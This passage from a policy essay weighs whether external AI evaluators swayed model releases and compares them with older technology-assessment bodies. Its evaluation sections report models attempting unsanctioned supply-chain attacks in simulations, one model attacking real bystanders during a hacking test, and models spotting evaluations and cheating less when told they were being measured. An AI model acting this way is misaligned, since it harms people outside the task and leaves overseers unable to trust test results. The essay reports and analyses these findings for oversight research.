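An earlier pair of models is better evidence of how much depends on the company. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic let only a small group use the model. AISI then measured similar abilities in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had made available in ChatGPT. The companies therefore made opposite release decisions about models with similar results from the same evaluator. They may have had different safeguards or commercial reasons, but AISI's measurements cannot explain the difference. The claim that AISI caused Anthropic's restriction is "not shown".

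### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

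The AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the Critical level. This is useful outside confirmation, but it came after the rating and so did not lead to it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level for Astra |
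| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and announces restrictions |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | AISI publishes findings from its tests before that release |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical |
| 1 December | AISI publishes the Zero Energy results |

AISI probably tested GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy only after that model's release. If it began building the range after its April report, five months of work would have lasted until September at the earliest. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before that model's release, so OpenAI could have seen the results in time. But OpenAI had already rated the previous Astra model Critical and applied restrictions suited to that level. The claim that Zero Energy changed either release is "not shown".

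The test also had limits that matter for release decisions. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results are evidence of what the models can do if someone removes or defeats their safeguards, not of what an ordinary customer can do. AISI did not test in this exercise whether those safeguards would hold. The findings may influence defenders more than release decisions, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience.

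### A serious finding with no visible effect

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI also tested whether the model would carry out attacks without being asked. It gave the model simulated security exercises and watched for attempted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that outsiders rely on. The model attempted these in 29.2 per cent of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It carried out unauthorised activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had.

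The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) appeared on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. By then OpenAI had described Astra as its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that most reliably did what people intended. To support this, OpenAI had its own tests, which tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing a set task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

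The two tests used different situations, so both results can be correct. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block this kind of activity, and OpenAI may have thought that those classifiers and its new monitoring dealt with the problem. OpenAI may also have changed something privately after hearing from AISI. It credits "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" for making Astra more robust, but doesn't say whose testing led to which fixes. There is no known public change to the release following AISI's finding, so any effect is "not shown".

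If AISI had published the finding on 2 September, OpenAI would have had to explain before the launch why the two tests disagreed. Publishing afterwards still helps customers decide how to use the model, but gives the company less reason to reconsider the release.

### When did outside testing make a difference?

Outside testers have been most successful at getting developers to fix specific faults that could be repaired quickly. Developers usually want to fix such faults anyway, because a broken safeguard is embarrassing and someone may exploit it. There is much less evidence that testers have affected whether a company releases a model at all. The closest case is Apollo's advice about an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic released a later version within weeks.

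The largest restrictions involved either the American government or the developer's own policy. The government's own testers had helped examine Fable before launch, and in June 2026 the government acted on a report from Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models. An evaluator's influence may therefore depend less on its own power than on whether an official with power acts on its findings.

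| Outside test | What followed | Verdict | Main other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two flaws fixed | Well supported | OpenAI might have found them later |
| AISI and CAISI: Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | Safeguards restructured | Well supported | Anthropic's own testing |
| Apollo: Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Later version released instead | Plausible | Normal development |
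| AISI: GPT-5.5 | Safeguards updated | Plausible | OpenAI's own testing |
| Amazon: Fable 5 | New classifier | Well supported | Pressure from the ban |
| Amazon: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawal for nearly three weeks | Plausible | The government's dispute with Anthropic |
| CAISI: Fable 5 | Export controls lifted | Not shown | Talks between Anthropic and officials |
| CAISI: GPT-5.6 | General release delayed | Plausible | White House caution |
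| AISI: Claude Mythos Preview | Release to a small group only | Not shown | Anthropic's own choice |
| Several testers: GPT-6 Astra | Delay and limits on advanced use | Not shown | OpenAI's own framework |
| AISI: GPT-6 Astra, supply-chain attacks | Nothing visible | Not shown | – |
| SecureBio: GPT-6.2 Astra | Refusals restored | Plausible | OpenAI's own testing |
| AISI: Zero Energy | Nothing visible | Not shown | – |

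## How far does the older record apply to AI?

Three of the 13 claims about AI testing are "well supported", a rating that only NICE earned among the older bodies. This does not show that AI testers are better assessors, because most of their successes are repairs to a safeguard, which are much smaller decisions than whether to build a missile defence. The testers also work under different conditions, some of which make influence easier.

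| Condition | Older bodies | AI evaluators | Influence of AI evaluators, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A legislature, or a government that pays | Usually the company that built the model | More likely on repairs, less likely on whether to release |
| Time taken | One to two years for a full OTA report | Days or weeks | More likely |
| Subject | Probable effects on society | What an existing model does | More likely, but on fewer questions |
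| Access to information | OTA had a legal right to federal agencies' data | Mostly the company's consent | Less likely |

### Why the conditions matter

NICE and the National Center for Health Care Technology advised officials who had to accept or refuse each treatment. An AI company spends its own money and loses sales if it waits, so an evaluator is less likely to keep a whole model off the market than those bodies were to block a treatment. Evaluators can get problems fixed more easily than OTA could, because the people who invited them can change the product, while OTA needed a majority in both houses of Congress.

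Fast assessment helps because the findings can arrive before the launch decision, as SecureBio's did for GPT-6.2 Astra. Collingridge's dilemma also suggests that the days before a launch are a fairly good time to assess a model, since it already exists but customers do not yet depend on it. But by then the company has paid for the training, so it can still add a classifier cheaply, while abandoning the model would waste most of that money.

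Measurements are also harder to dismiss than forecasts. If a tester reports that a certain prompt bypasses a safeguard, the developer can try the prompt the same day. Nobody in 1986 could check OTA's projection of how many farms there would be in 2000.

When developers decide who can test their models, evaluators are less likely to have influence, because they cannot affect the release of a model they never see. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that only American organisations vetted Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in early September. It was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Testers who want to be invited back also have a reason to be tactful, although AISI did publish its awkward finding about GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks.

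OTA's legal right covered federal agencies, not private companies, so it would not have solved this problem. Testers can also get better access when a company consents than they would under a legal order. Companies have given testers versions of their models without safeguards, along with advice on getting the best performance from them. A company forced to cooperate might hand over only the model.

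### Right about the model, silent about society

Capability tests should be more accurate than OTA's forecasts, because they measure what existing models can do and other testers can repeat the tests. When they are wrong, they usually underestimate the model. Breaking into a network is proof of the capability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or instructions.

Even an accurate test of an AI model leaves out most of what a legislator wants to know. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, but the damage such models do to real companies also depends on how many criminals try, how often they get past the safeguards, how well the targets defend themselves and how much each break-in costs. If the test gave the exact success rate against an undefended network, but the estimate of each of the other four factors could be ten times too high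 or too low, the estimate of total damage could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either direction. OTA's milk forecast went wrong in a similar way, because the growth hormone worked but few farmers used it.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's first report on AI trends as data on what systems can do and states that it is not meant to recommend policy. The report found that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. This is a useful measure of a safeguard, but it doesn't show how many people would be willing to spend those hours.

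### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a vaccine, an AI model may behave differently when its inputs resemble a test. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. Some were weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

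In 96 per cent of cases in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as people intend, for example by giving it a chance to cheat. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

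The 96 per cent figure measures how often the thought came up, not how often it changed what the model did. Anthropic has published a figure closer to the second. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

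A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. It cheated in 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced cheating from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and used the prompt change that had seemed most revealing, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

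OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially. The scores moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

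The two findings are compatible, because peralice's extra line also revealed what the test was measuring. If that explains the difference, evaluators should worry less about whether a model suspects a test than about whether it guesses the test's purpose. AISI's result is troubling because a model that suspects an alignment evaluation has nearly guessed the purpose.

Bad behaviour in a test is still a warning. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers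 advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

Good behaviour in a test is now less reassuring, at least from a model that often suspects it is being tested, and this is the kind of result a company most wants to publish before a launch. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model that suspects a test could hide its ability to break into a network, for example, but could not fake it.

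### What parliaments and citizens' panels have done on AI

Parliamentary offices study social questions that capability tests leave out. In July 2023, the governing bodies of both chambers of the French parliament asked its technology assessment office, OPECST, to examine generative AI, and the office reported 16 months later. *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) covers jobs, copyright, energy use, elections and the dominance of English. It gives no estimate of the effect on economic growth because the French Treasury's economists thought it was too early to make one.

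None of OPECST's 18 recommendations would have allowed or stopped a particular model. The closest to a deployment decision was to renew Confiance.ai, a programme costing €3.75 million a year that helped French industry build trustworthy AI into its processes. Five recommendations concerned an international summit in Paris in February 2025, and one was for OPECST itself to monitor the government's AI policy permanently. According to OPECST's published minutes, a member asked what should follow from the report when the rapporteurs presented it.

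The report was also too late to shape Europe's main AI law, which had come into force that August. OPECST called the EU's rules complex and unhelpful to innovation, but it could only hope to influence how officials applied or later amended them.

OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026) records a hearing in April 2026 at which the office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, said that its 2024 report had predicted some recent developments but that others were arriving sooner than anyone there had imagined. While preparing that report, the rapporteurs had heard opposite forecasts from the AI researchers Yann LeCun, who expected progress to slow, and Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI with general human abilities might come very soon. At the hearing, Patrick Pérez, who runs the French laboratory Kyutai, said that language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields within a year.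 LeCun's forecast looks wrong so far.

Other offices have worked on narrower subjects. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024) looked at election campaigns, the use of AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of the technology. Nineteen members and associates of the European network contributed (EPTA 2024). In March 2025, ITA's *Generative AI* (2025) announced a study for the Austrian parliament on how to use generative AI sensibly in a democracy. In Britain, POST's briefing *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) covered jobs and working conditions. EPTA chose energy and urban mobility as its joint topics for 2025 and 2026, though EPTA (2026) lists a new German project on the risks of AI agents.

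Citizens have deliberated about AI too. In November 2025, an assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes these proposals and a survey of 734 people. In spring 2026, 99 people attended a one-day meeting in Edinburgh. The resulting report covered skills, health data and democratic oversight, and called for a citizens' assembly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

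An Irish parliamentary committee on AI has twice recommended a citizens' assembly on the technology, though neither recommendation is a decision about deployment. The first was among the 85 proposals in the committee's first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee repeated the recommendation in its second interim report, which came out in June 2026.

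None of this work is known to have influenced a law or a company's decision to release a model, so any effect on deployment is "not shown". Some of it is recent, and conceptual use takes time to appear. But these studies and panels mostly advised people who had no specific decision to make about a model. The consensus conferences in Britain and Austria had the same weakness.

### Reviving OTA

The oldest proposal is for Congress to reopen OTA, which would at least have real decisions to inform. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years,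 and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Members voting on such bills need answers to questions that no capability test can settle. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether such a pause would cover a programmer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. OTA was good at breaking down questions like this, as when it distinguished the use of lie detector tests in criminal investigations from their use in routine screening.

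The main objection is delay, because a report that takes OTA's usual one to two years would describe models that companies had already replaced. A revived office also could not test models itself under the 1972 Act, so it would depend on data from government testers and from companies that it had no ordinary right to question. Supporters could answer that laws last longer than models, and that a careful report on liability or labour would stay current longer than a test result.

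The old charge of bias would return as well, especially now that the parties disagree about the revival itself.

### A licensing body

Under a licensing system, a company could not release a powerful model until a public body approved it. This would give assessors the power to block a release, which they have nearly always lacked. Current American law is far from this. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as concerned with transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

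OTA's arithmetic about lie detectors also applies to a licensing body, which would block some safe models and approve some dangerous ones. Suppose companies submit 100 models a year, two of them are dangerous, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time for both safe and dangerous models. In most years the body would block both dangerous models, along with about ten safe ones. Further tests could clear some of the safe models. Blocking the rest might be justified if a dangerous release could kill many people, but it would not be if the likely harm were modest.

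Lorica also asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. The question is about a proposal for companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, but it applies at least as strongly to licences. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work, or used to work, for the companies that make them. A licensing body would have to hire some of these people and might come to see risks as the industry does. Expensive tests would also favour large companies over new competitors.

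Industry can influence an assessor through politicians as well, as the 2026 increase in NICE's threshold showed.

Several overlapping licences would add to the cost. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI law is worth having only if it replaces the states' separate rules. A single national body would avoid duplication, but its mistakes would apply nationwide, and the industry would gain more by capturing it.

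Jones reports that a bill due before the British parliament in September 2026 would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI and require the government to monitor and restrict its possible precursors. Even a complete ban like this would need assessors to decide which systems counted as precursors.

### Evaluators with the power to delay

A more limited proposal would let an evaluator delay a release for a fixed time while the evaluator finished testing or the company responded to its findings. That power could have forced OpenAI to respond to AISI's finding about supply-chain attacks before launching GPT-6 Astra.

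The older record gives this proposal some support, because waiting for an assessment seems to have restricted technology more reliably than the assessment's findings did. The French government held back genetically modified crops until its citizens' conference, and Dutch politicians paused animal cloning during the Rathenau Institute's debate.

The argument against holding back a technology during an assessment is that the delay does the same harm even if the assessor finds nothing wrong. Old people in much of the United States had to wait for Medicare to cover influenza vaccine while the government ran its trial. Delaying an AI model could likewise keep a useful tool from people who defend computer networks. A short deadline for the assessment would limit the harm, but a company might then supply information slowly and let the time run out.

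Evaluators who could stop a company's launch might also lose some of their access. A company that now sends engineers to help them might send lawyers instead. But staying purely advisory offers only limited protection, since it did not save the National Center for Health Care Technology from its opponents.

National borders are a further limit. A British power to delay releases would not have affected the initial release of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Delaying a public release also would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

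### Asking the public

Public deliberation would address questions that testers have no special authority to answer, such as how many false alarms people should tolerate from a safeguard, or how much risk justifies holding back a useful product. In 2024, OPECST recommended a version of this, a national negotiation about AI among government, employers and unions.

A lay panel could not keep up with individual AI model releases. The Danish board expected to spend about a year organising a consensus conference, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. A panel could more realistically advise on a rule that would last several years, such as the level of danger at which an evaluator may delay a launch.

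Organisers can also steer a panel through the questions and experts they offer it. The organisers of Austria's conference steered theirs by avoiding controversial topics. The EPFL AI Center, which ran the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva, belongs to a technical university with an interest in public support for AI research, though that does not show that it steered anyone. A parliament that wanted independent advice could appoint organisers with no stake in AI and promise to answer the panel before parliament voted.
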